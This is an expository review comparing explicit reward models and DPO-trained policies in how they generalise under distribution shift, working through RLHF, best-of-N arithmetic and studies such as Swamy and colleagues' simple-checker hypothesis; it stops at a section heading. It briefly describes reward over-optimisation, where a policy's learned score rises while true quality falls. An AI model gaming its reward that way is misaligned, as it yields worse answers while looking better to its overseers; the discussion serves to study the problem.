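# Reward models versus policies under distribution shift in multimodal reasoning

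## What is compared, and how a scorer can be measured against a generator

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers, and a policy is one that writes them. Developers of language models train both, often from the same starting network and the same records of which answers people preferred. In use, both receive questions, images and answers unlike any in those records, and a common view is that the reward model handles them better. If so, a developer with limited data should train a reward model and use it to select or shape the policy's answers, instead of training the policy on the data directly. This view developed around text-only chatbots. It is less settled whether it holds for multimodal reasoning, where a model has to take facts from an image and combine them over several steps.

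### Policies, reward models and how developers train them

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action, so the policy is the model that writes answers. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y, building the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. When a VLM answers a question about a chart, the prompt x consists of the chart and the question.

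A reward model takes the prompt and a finished answer and returns a number r(x, y), higher for better answers. Developers usually build one from a language model. They replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with a small layer that turns the same state into a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that state (4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B). Training then adjusts the whole network along with the new layer. A scorer with its own output layer is an explicit reward model. It can share an architecture, a starting point and a training set with a policy.

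Most reward models are outcome reward models, which score only the whole answer, while process reward models score each step of a solution. A program that checks an answer against known rules or a known solution produces a rule-based reward. It is not a reward model because it has no learned weights, and so there is no training data for new inputs to differ from.

The simplest way to train a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means collecting good answers and training the model to reproduce them. Good answers are expensive to collect, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Preference data therefore consist of comparisons, each with a prompt, an answer that a person or another model preferred, and an answer that lost.

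The usual bridge from such choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a score lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer's score for one prompt changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns to rank answers but learns no score that separates right from wrong, and it will rank one of two wrong answers above the other.

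Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model as SFT left it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because of distribution shift. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it stops the policy from wandering too far from the answers on which the reward model is accurate. The danger is over-optimisation, in which the policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its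 true quality falls.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the RLHF quantity has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

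r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The remaining term, β ln(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. DPO replaces the reward model's score with this term and trains the policy to make the recorded preferences more probable.

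A policy trained with DPO can therefore also score answers, as an implicit reward model. If training triples the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B, the log-ratios are ln 3 and −ln 2, and with β = 0.1 the formula gives A a 54% chance of being preferred. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. So if explicit and implicit reward models behave differently on new data, the cause must be what training finds rather than a limit on what the implicit form can express.

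A reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-N, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This requires N times as much generation for every question.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. In visual reasoning, it takes several forms.

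| What is new | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Prompt shift | Printed bar charts in training, photographs of hand-drawn ones in the test |
| Question wording | Prompt shift | "Which year had the highest sales?" becomes "When did sales peak?" |
| Rules | Prompt shift that also changes the right answer | Red tiles block the path in the training mazes, blue tiles in the test mazes |
| Author of the answers | Response shift | A reward model trained on one VLM's two-line answers has to score another VLM's page-long solutions |
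| Wording or language of an answer, with the same meaning | Token-level shift, a kind of response shift | A correct geometry solution arrives in French instead of English |
| Subject matter | Domain shift | Charts in training, circuit diagrams in the test |

New rules are the most severe of these shifts because the same maze then has a different solution. A policy that still follows the old rules gives wrong answers, and a reward model that still applies them scores those answers highly. When only the style of chart changes, a model that behaves as it did before may still be right.

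Response shift affects only the scorer, because a policy does not have to read other models' answers. It can occur even when the questions stay the same, because RLHF changes the policy, and its answers drift away from those in the reward model's training set. Liu and colleagues note that good prediction on the original mix of prompts and answers does not guarantee good behaviour on the mix that the optimised policy produces.

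The kinds of shift also tend to occur together. Suppose an experimenter replaces printed charts with hand-drawn ones, and the policy answering questions about them starts to make different mistakes, perhaps misreading axis labels where it used to make arithmetic errors. The reward model must now judge unfamiliar errors about unfamiliar images, and if its accuracy falls, the experimenter can't tell which change is responsible. Separating the two effects requires a test that holds either the answers or the images fixed.

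### Where the question comes from

In an early and influential research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it with reinforcement learning. They listed distribution shift as one of the obstacles. They wrote that a change in what the agent observes could make the policy's output useless but, contrary to today's common view, that the problem is "more severe for the reward model".

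They gave two reasons for this. First, a reward model should be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, because it has to steer the agent towards untried good behaviour and away from untried bad behaviour. Second, fine-tuning can sometimes rescue a failed policy if the reward model is still intact, whereas the scheme's only comparable remedy for a failed reward model is more feedback from the user.

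This claim is about the consequences of each failure, not about whether reward models fail more often than policies or lose accuracy faster. In the experiment that Leike and colleagues cite for the rescue, the reward model in fact generalized better than the policy. Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a policy and a reward model in a simple grid world and then changed its physics so that red squares could no longer move. They froze the reward model and used its rewards to train the policy further on the test episodes, and the policy's success rate rose to 69.3%.

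So the scorer remained useful in a world where the policy needed retraining. But the shift favored the scorer, because making red squares immovable changes how an agent can reach a goal without changing what counts as reaching it. If the experimenters had changed the meaning of the instructions instead, the frozen reward model would have taught the policy the wrong thing. A scorer should be more reliable when the way to reach a right answer changes but the test for one does not, and differences in which kind of change each experiment contains may explain much of the later disagreement.

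Leike and colleagues also stated the premise behind the opposite view, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. This difference in difficulty is now known as the generation-verification gap. They noted an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, but added that the premise holds again if the user also wants an explanation. Multiple-choice questions about images are close to this exception. A scorer more or less has to solve the problem itself to judge the bare answer "C", but if it is given a written solution, it can check the steps.

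Work on preference learning reversed the 2018 position. Rafailov and colleagues asked how a DPO policy generalises compared with learning from an explicit reward function, and they ran a first test. They trained one policy with DPO and one with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, then had both summarise news articles. GPT-4 judged the DPO policy's summaries better than the reference summaries 36% of the time, and the PPO policy's 26% of the time. On Reddit posts the figures had been about 61% and 57%. The explicit reward model brought no visible advantage under this shift. Rafailov and colleagues concluded only that DPO policies can generalise about as well, and they called for more study. That caution seems right, because they tested only one new domain and the news articles came with different reference summaries, so the fall in win rate is not purely a measure of lost skill.

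Other results pointed the other way. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of fine-tuning on preferences. Some methods train only on a fixed set of preference pairs. In on-policy methods, the current policy writes new answers, and a reward model trained on those same pairs scores them. On-policy methods generally gave better results, most clearly where the reference policy would seldom write the best answers. They found this surprising because both approaches start from the same data.

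Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this explanation tacitly assumes that reward models generalise better than policies do. Fresh answers from a changing policy lie outside the preference data, so their only labels come from the reward model, and training on those labels helps only if enough of them are right.

The experiments of Tajwar and colleagues support that assumption less than they seem to. In their synthetic tests, the true reward depended on answer length. In one test, the shortest answer was the best, and policies trained on fresher samples reached short answers sooner. The reward model had to extrapolate, but "shorter is better" is presumably among the easiest patterns for a network to extend. In a variant, they truncated about 95% of the answers in the preference data to short lengths, so the reward model had already seen many answers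 near the optimum, while the reference policy still wrote long ones. Fresh sampling helped there too, and its advantage on the reward model's own score was larger than before. These results suggest that on-policy training can help when the policy starts far from the optimum, even if the reward model was trained on answers near it.

By then the assumption was becoming widely accepted. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states that DPO is simpler to optimise but generalises less well, and it rates classic RLHF as "Strong" on out-of-distribution data.

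### Ranking and writing do not share a scale

"Generalises better" has no obvious meaning when one model ranks answers and the other writes them. The standard measure for a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. The standard measure for a policy on reasoning problems is the share it solves, and random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and close to 0% on free-text ones.

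If a reward model's ranking accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on new images, while a policy that writes free-text answers goes from solving 50% of problems to 30%, the policy has lost more in percentage points (20 against 15). But the reward model has lost a larger share of its accuracy above chance. It has lost half, going from 30 points above guessing to 15, while the policy has lost two fifths. Both measures are defensible, so which model looks more robust depends on which one is used.

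Ranking accuracy also depends on how the pairs were chosen, because a correct solution is easier to tell from gibberish than from a solution with one misread axis label. If the wrong answers in the new test set are cruder than those in the old one, a reward model can appear to improve under shift without having learned anything that transfers.

The two measures can disagree even for a single network. Suppose a DPO policy is tested on an unfamiliar kind of diagram. The reference policy gave the right answer with probability 1% and a tempting wrong answer with probability 60%, and training changed these to 3% and 50%. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of each new probability to the old one. The right answer's probability has tripled while the wrong one's has fallen, so the network ranks the pair correctly. But when it has to write an answer, it produces the wrong one about 17 times as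 often as the right one, so it has generalised to this diagram as a scorer but not as a generator. Conversely, if training lowers the right answer's probability, the policy can still usually write that answer while the implicit reward ranks it below a wrong one.

### Three comparisons in use

Researchers have dealt with this in three ways, and readers often treat the results as if they bore on one question.

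Comparison (a) measures how accurately an explicit reward model and an implicit one rank the same pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example. Because both models do the same task on the same scale, the result is easy to interpret, and it is direct evidence on whether a separate scorer ranks unfamiliar answers better than a policy's log-probabilities do. It doesn't directly measure how well the policy writes, for the reason given in the diagram example. Swamy and colleagues also point out a confound. An ordinary DPO model differs from an explicit reward model in two ways: it builds its score token by token from the policy's probabilities, and its training ties it to a reference policy. Finding out which difference matters requires a third model that has the token-by-token score but no reference policy.

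Comparison (b) measures the share of problems solved by best-of-N selection and by a fine-tuned policy. Both produce answers, so they can be compared directly, and the result helps a developer decide whether to train a scorer or a generator on the available data. Rafailov and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison on text dialogue, without any shift in the questions. They found that DPO did about as well as, or better than, using a learned reward model to pick the best of 128 answers.

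Comparison (b) alone cannot show that the reward model caused an improvement. Best-of-N usually leaves the original policy unchanged, while fine-tuning on a narrow data set may damage abilities that the policy had. If best-of-N does better on new images, the reason may be a good scorer or simply that the policy avoided this damage. Best-of-N also gets N attempts, while the fine-tuned policy often gets one. A fairer test gives the fine-tuned policy N attempts as well, takes a majority vote among them, and reports how the original policy does without a scorer.

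Comparison (c) sets a policy trained by reinforcement learning against one trained by SFT, and measures both by the share of problems they solve. The result can show that one way of training policies holds up better under shift than another, but its bearing on reward models is indirect at best. In mathematics and many visual puzzles, a program supplies the reward, so the experiment involves no reward model. Even when a learned reward model supplies the reward, reinforcement learning differs from SFT in other ways. The policy practises on its own answers instead of someone else's, and the algorithm lowers the probability of answers that score below average, which SFT never does. Either difference could explain better results on new problems. Swamy and colleagues cite a study by Chu and colleagues (2025), which makes comparison (c) on visual reasoning tasks, as evidence that reward models generalise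 better, but that inference needs a further argument about why reinforcement learning helps.

Comparison (a) is the most direct evidence for the narrow claim about reward models, and comparison (b) comes next, provided the controls are in place. A developer who only wants the best answers would reasonably reverse that order.

### A worked case: the better of two answers

Even with good controls, the conclusion from comparison (b) depends on how one reports the gain. The smallest case, best-of-2, shows this.

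Suppose a policy solves each problem with probability p, and that its two attempts are independent. Both attempts are right with probability p², and then the choice does not matter. Both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and then no scorer can help. In the remaining cases, which have probability 2p(1−p), one attempt is right and one is wrong. If the reward model picks the right one from such a mixed pair with probability a, best-of-2 solves a share

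p² + 2p(1−p)a

of the problems. On familiar images let p = 0.5 and a = 0.8. Best-of-2 then solves 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%, a gain of 15 points over a single attempt. On unfamiliar images let both models get worse, the policy to p = 0.2 and the reward model to a = 0.7. Best-of-2 now solves 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 26.4%, a gain of 6.4 points.

With correct arithmetic, one researcher could report from the same results that the reward model's benefit fell by more than half, and another could report that selection held up, because the reward model raised accuracy by 30% of the base rate before the shift and by 32% after it.

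Subtracting p from the formula gives a gain of p(1−p)(2a−1). The factor p(1−p) depends on the policy and reflects how often mixed pairs occur. The factor (2a−1) depends on the reward model and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect scoring. In the example it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the reward model has deteriorated. Dividing the gain by the base rate p leaves (1−p)(2a−1), which obscures this decline because the policy also got worse, raising 1−p. The raw gain exaggerates the decline. If the reward model had stayed at a = 0.8, the gain would still have dropped from 15 points to 9.6, because the weaker policy produces fewer mixed pairs.

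A better measure of the scorer is the share of the possible gain it achieves. A perfect scorer would pick a correct answer whenever at least one attempt was right, which is on 75% of problems before the shift and 36% after it. The actual reward model gained 15 of a possible 25 points before the shift (60%) and 6.4 of a possible 16 after it (40%). For best-of-2, this share equals 2a−1 and does not depend on the policy's accuracy. Readers can calculate the share from any best-of-N study that reports the accuracy of a single attempt, of the selected answer, and of a perfect selector on the same samples.

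The calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard, which isn't true of any real test set. If a policy always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average is still 50%, but mixed pairs never occur, so best-of-2 gains nothing however good the scorer is. Distribution shift can push a policy towards this pattern, for instance when it can read some of the new charts but not others. The gain from selection then disappears, even though the reward model would still rank a mixed pair as well as before.

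## Why a reward model might generalise better: simple checkers and complex generators

Everything a reward model has learned comes from the preference data and the language model it was built on. A policy trained with DPO draws on the same two sources. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* starts from the puzzle this creates. If both models start as the same network and train on the same comparisons, training a reward model first should gain nothing.

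The data-processing inequality from information theory makes the puzzle harder, because processing data can lose information about their source but can't add any. Fitting a reward model to people's choices is a form of processing, so it can't add information about their preferences. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't either, since only the reward model labels them. Unlike a robot, which observes how the world responds when it tries a new movement, a language model that writes a new answer only appends tokens to its own text.

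Two traditional arguments for reinforcement learning don't help much here. One is that practice lets an agent learn to recover from its mistakes, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. The other is that reward functions come from a smaller family of functions than policies do, so fewer examples are needed to identify the right one. But developers often use reward models at least as large as the policy.

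### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. Let Π be the set of policies that a network can represent, and R the set of reward functions that the reward models can represent. Every policy also defines a reward function, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

r_π(x, y) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … = log π(y|x)

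R(Π) is the set of all such functions. By the theorem, if R = R(Π), RLHF has the same solutions as direct maximum likelihood. Direct maximum likelihood means choosing the policy whose r_π makes the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, which is DPO without the reference policy.

In the proof, reward model training and direct training maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y|x). RLHF then trains a policy to maximise average reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its answers. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r̂. Since e^(log π̂) = π̂, reinforcement learning returns the same policy that direct training found. For example, if direct training puts 60%, 30% and 10% on three answers, the reward model scores them ln 0.6, ln 0.3 and ln 0.1,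 and reinforcement learning turns these scores back into 60%, 30% and 10%.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Reward models and policies cover exactly the same reward functions.
- Every training stage finds the true optimum of its objective.
- Both methods fit the preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula.
- There is no reference policy, and an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. A second theorem restores the reference policy and shows that RLHF matches DPO. It also requires that the network can represent the policies that would be optimal if training could choose among all possible policies.

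The theorem does not assume that the preference data are plentiful or cover every kind of answer, so a shortage of data alone can't explain why one method would beat the other.

### An experiment that contradicts the theorem

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. They tried to match the theorem's conditions closely by starting the policy and the reward model from the same SFT model and training both on the same preference data. The reward model differed only by one added output layer.

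The two-stage method was online DPO. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new preference pair. The experimenters then trained the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss. Ordinary, or offline, DPO used the same loss and settings but trained on the human pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The win rates, in per cent, were:

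| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT policy | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT policy beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. For the smaller model, a second pass over the human pairs added 2.5 points, while a pass over pairs labelled by the reward model added 9.6. A win rate measured on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the ranking of the two online variants at 2.8B is unreliable, but their advantage over offline DPO is probably real.

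The advantage doesn't seem to come from using GPT-4o as the judge. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also computed a measure that doesn't use GPT-4o, the regularised likelihood that both methods are supposed to maximise. A round of online DPO improved the offline DPO policy on this measure too, so offline training had not reached the optimum that the theorem assumes it reaches.

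### Explanations that did not hold up

Swamy and colleagues consider several reasons for the gap. The simplest is that feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful than feedback on someone else's. They reject this by argument rather than by experiment. The feedback comes from a model trained on the old data, and one could in principle use that model to compute the optimal policy without sampling. This shows that fresh samples are not logically necessary, but they may still help a real training algorithm, which can't carry out that computation.

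The KL penalty is another possible explanation for the gap between online and offline methods. Offline methods provably need preference data that cover more of the possible answers to keep the policy near the reference policy. But adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap completely, and some methods without a reference policy perform well. The online and offline runs in the table also used the same form of regularisation. Swamy and colleagues still regard the KL penalty as a contributing factor.

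Extra samples might also make the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. If so, adding more should raise the win rate further. But when the experimenters added prompts from the SFT data, nearly tripling the online training set, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

Reward models may also make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this is true of some problems, such as solving a maze. A reward model only needs to learn that a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is better than one that doesn't, and it can learn this from many kinds of paths. A policy has to learn the right direction at every cell.

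To test this explanation on summaries, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower data set from the SFT policy's own samples, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and online DPO on top of it reached 65.2%, a gain nearly as large as before. But online DPO from the SFT policy reached only 58.8%, so its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of sample. Yet one would also expect a smaller lead if part of the original advantage came from giving the policy feedback on its own answers.

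They do not reject the idea that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. But they find that explicit reward models already have an advantage on familiar answers, so they look for a cause that does not depend on distribution shift.

### The simple-checker hypothesis

The explanation that checkers are simpler than generators has its roots in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to do this when the observed behaviour is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their argument that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A learner who copies a driver has to reproduce a response to every situation on the road, whereas one who infers what the driver cares about, such as speed, distance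 from other cars and staying in lane, needs to find only a few weights and can then compute a route.

Succinctness saves data only if the learner searches among succinct functions. Swamy and colleagues point out that the classical argument assumes far fewer candidate reward functions than candidate policies, which is false when both use the same network architecture. They rely instead on the observation that large networks can represent very complicated functions, but ordinary training tends to find simple ones and needs fewer examples to find them. Researchers disagree about why this happens. If it does, training a reward model effectively searches only a small subset of R, called R_sim, however large the network is.

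The hypothesis has three steps:

1. On many tasks, the true reward function is simpler than the policy that maximises it.
2. A network therefore learns a good reward model from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy.
3. Reinforcement learning returns only policies that are optimal for some reward function in R_sim, so RLHF in effect searches a small part of Π, while DPO searches all of it.

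Swamy and colleagues also prove a version of the equivalence theorem for this case. If the network can represent the optimal policy for every reward function in R_sim, then RLHF gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to those policies. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the reward model restricts which policies the learner can choose without adding information about people's preferences. A good restriction can help the learner find a better policy from the same data. In principle, DPO could be restricted in the same way, but there is no obvious way to tell which policies are optimal for simple rewards without first finding the rewards.

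It may seem odd that one object should be harder to learn than another when a formula converts each into the other. The conversion is expensive in one direction. For the usual RLHF objective, the optimal policy chooses each token with probability

π*(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · average of e^(r/β)

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the answer after that token. Suppose the reward is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β = 1. After one opening word the reference policy goes on to a correct answer half the time, and after another only a tenth of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the first word's probability by 0.5e² + 0.5 ≈ 4.2 and the second's by 0.1e² + 0.9 ≈ 1.6, and then rescales. The reward function pays no attention to opening words, but the policy needs the right factor for every word at every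 point in the answer. Those factors depend on the habits of the reference policy as well as on the reward.

An implicit reward model is made of these same token probabilities, so on this account DPO has to learn the complex generator even when it only needs to rank two finished answers. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2026), Razin and colleagues dispute that this is why implicit reward models rank answers less well.

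### Tests of the hypothesis

If the reward function for summaries is simple, a small network should be able to learn it. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for best-of-N selection, with N up to 25. When the reward model was much smaller than the policy, it selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model gave no visible benefit, but a larger policy did improve the results.

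This fits the hypothesis but has another possible explanation. All the reward models learned from the same set of about 93,000 training pairs, and human preferences between summaries are noisy. If the noise or the number of pairs limits the reward models' accuracy, extra parameters will not help, whether the true reward is simple or complicated. The benefit of a larger policy is only weak evidence that good summarising policies are complex, because a larger policy starts out better at language.

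The more demanding tests removed the presumed difference in difficulty between checking an answer and producing one. In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries. Choosing a single token involves no planning, so checking and producing should be equally hard, and two words come close to that case. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%. That gain was 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full summaries.

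However, short answers may reduce the variety of candidates as well as the need for planning. The experiment sampled the 25 candidates at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable tokens. With only two words to choose, many of the candidates may have been identical, leaving the reward model little to select from. Online DPO would then fail to help even with a perfect and very simple reward model. Repeating the test at a higher temperature would help to separate the two explanations.

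The other test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary occur, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. The model is not given the reference, so a perfect scorer would have to encode the reference for every post, and a model that encoded it could output it as the summary. Swamy and colleagues ranked training summaries by ROUGE-L, trained a reward model on the rankings, and evaluated with ROUGE-L too. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and the additional round of online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358, so the first offline policy could still be improved.

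The hypothesis predicted this result, but an inaccurate reward model could also explain it. A reward model that has to predict the wording of a summary it has never seen will probably give inaccurate scores, and training against inaccurate scores doesn't help. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a reward that is complicated but that the reward model still learns well.

The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the policy would no longer need the restriction to simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues trained on various fractions of the preference data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points between offline DPO and online DPO. They suggest that the gap would begin to close on summarisation only with far more data than they had. That may be right, but then the experiment didn't use enough data to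 test the prediction.

Swamy and colleagues describe their result as a failure to falsify the hypothesis, which seems about right. The hypothesis explains most of their findings, and two predictions based on it came true. But the evidence comes from summarisation with one family of fairly small models, and no experiment measured how complex a reward function or a policy was. The two-word result fits the exception Leike and colleagues made for tasks with very few possible outcomes. When a policy answers a chart question with a single letter, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a reward model to have an advantage.

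### When one of the two models is too small

The equivalence theorem also fails when a network can't represent what it is supposed to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so only the limits of the two model classes matter. They judge a policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

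| | Reward models can represent the true reward | Reward models cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policies include the optimal one** | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
| **Policies do not include it** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win; they tie if both classes cover the same reward functions |

In the top right cell, RLHF trains the policy to score highly under a reward model with an error that more data will not correct. DPO never uses that reward model. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) similarly find that, for linear reward functions, RLHF can't avoid the error that arises when the true reward is outside the reward model's class. They also note that a reward function may need fewer parameters than a policy in problems with several dependent steps, which favours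 RLHF.

The bottom left cell is less obvious, because DPO has unlimited data there and still selects a poor policy. For example, suppose the reference policy writes excellent answers (true reward 6) 2% of the time, mediocre ones (reward 1) 49% of the time and bad ones (reward 0) 49% of the time, and let β = 1. Suppose also that the policy class is so limited that training can either change the share of excellent answers or shift weight between mediocre and bad ones, but not both.

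DPO trains on pairs of the reference policy's answers. Pairs of a mediocre and a bad answer are about 12 times as common as pairs of an excellent answer and a worse one, so DPO fits the data best by learning to prefer mediocre answers to bad ones. The share of excellent answers stays at 2%. RLHF with a correct reward model maximises reward, and the best policy it can reach writes excellent answers about 83% of the time. DPO does worse because it uses the policy's limited capacity to fit as many preferences as possible, and most of these are between answers that a good policy would rarely write.

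Shi and colleagues tested the main cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. They compared RLHF with a form of online DPO in which the true reward labelled the new pairs. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, RLHF did better. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better. These results confirm the direction of the theory, but the experimenters imposed the limits on purpose, so the results don't show whether a reward model or policy of ordinary size would run into them.

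They also reinterpret the ROUGE-L result as a case in which online sampling can't rescue DPO because the policy class is too small. But their proof covers online DPO with true preference labels, while the ROUGE-L experiment used labels from a learned reward model. A second pass of offline DPO also improved the score, so the size of the policy class does not seem to have been the obstacle at that point.

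Shi and colleagues find support for the simple-checker hypothesis when data is limited. In their task, each answer has two tokens, each token has d measured features, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. Given n comparisons, a reward model can exploit this simplicity to reduce its squared error to the order of k log d / n, while DPO's error can't fall below the order of d/n once n is large enough. The optimal policy for the first token depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next, so it can involve all d features even though the reward involves few.

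This advantage is easy to overestimate. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features, k is between about 170 and 310, and k log d is between about 1,400 and 2,600, so the reward model would have an advantage of roughly two or three times, ignoring constants that the bounds do not specify. The k log d / n bound also applies to an estimator that caps the number of features used, which is hard to compute in general. The error bound for their more practical estimator shrinks only with the square root of n. The lower bound for DPO requires on the order of d² comparisons, and at that point the practical estimator's bound is weaker than d/n. The proof therefore shows that simplicity can reduce the data needed, but not that ordinary reward model training achieves this reduction.

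In an experiment closer to practice, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the same GPT-2 network on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The explicit reward model learned preferences about both overall quality and safety better when data were scarce.

### From fewer examples to unfamiliar inputs

All of this concerns sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given number of examples. In the summarisation experiments, the training and test posts came from the same source, and the theorem about the two-token task concerns error on the training comparisons themselves. The online experiments include no prompt shift, but they do include a mild response shift, because the reward model ranked summaries from a policy that did not write most of the reward model's training data.

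Sample efficiency helps under distribution shift when the training data contain a few examples of the new kind. If 2% of the charts in a preference data set are hand-drawn, a model that learns from fewer examples will cope with hand-drawn charts sooner. If none are, learning efficiently from printed charts doesn't guarantee that the model will cope with hand-drawn ones. The reward model must have learned a rule that also applies to kinds of chart it has never seen, and a preference for simple functions can work against this. Suppose that in the training data the better of two chart answers is nearly always the one that states its units. "Prefer the answer with units" is much simpler than checking the answer against the chart, but it will fail once wrong answers include units too. To infer from sample efficiency that a reward model will generalise better under shift, we must therefore also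 assume that the simplest rule consistent with the data is the true one.

Ng and Russell's word "transferable" fits changes in which actions have new effects but the goal stays the same, like the immovable red squares in the grid world of Bahdanau and colleagues, so it does not supply the missing step. A language model's actions always have the same effect, which is to add one token. The nearest counterpart is replacing the base model that writes the answers. The reward function stays valid after that change, but the optimal token probabilities change with the reference policy. New images and questions are a different kind of change because the reward model has to process them too.

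A reward model that transfers well helps only if it is used to score responses to the new inputs. After ordinary RLHF, developers deploy the policy alone. The policy learned from the reward model's scores on the old prompts, and it has to generalise to new ones without further scoring. Best-of-N selection and further training on the new prompts do use the reward model to score responses to those prompts.

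Training a policy on its own samples may also help it hold up better, regardless of how simple the reward is. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT and found that, at similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities. They attribute this to on-policy training favouring solutions close to the original policy. If that explanation is right, the advantage should appear even with a rule-based reward.

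## Explicit and implicit reward models on text preference data

Several groups have made comparison (a), between explicit and implicit reward models, on text. Explicit reward models usually rank more accurately, but their lead varies a lot between experiments, and on mathematics and code they sometimes rank less accurately than implicit ones.

### Training on one data set and testing on others

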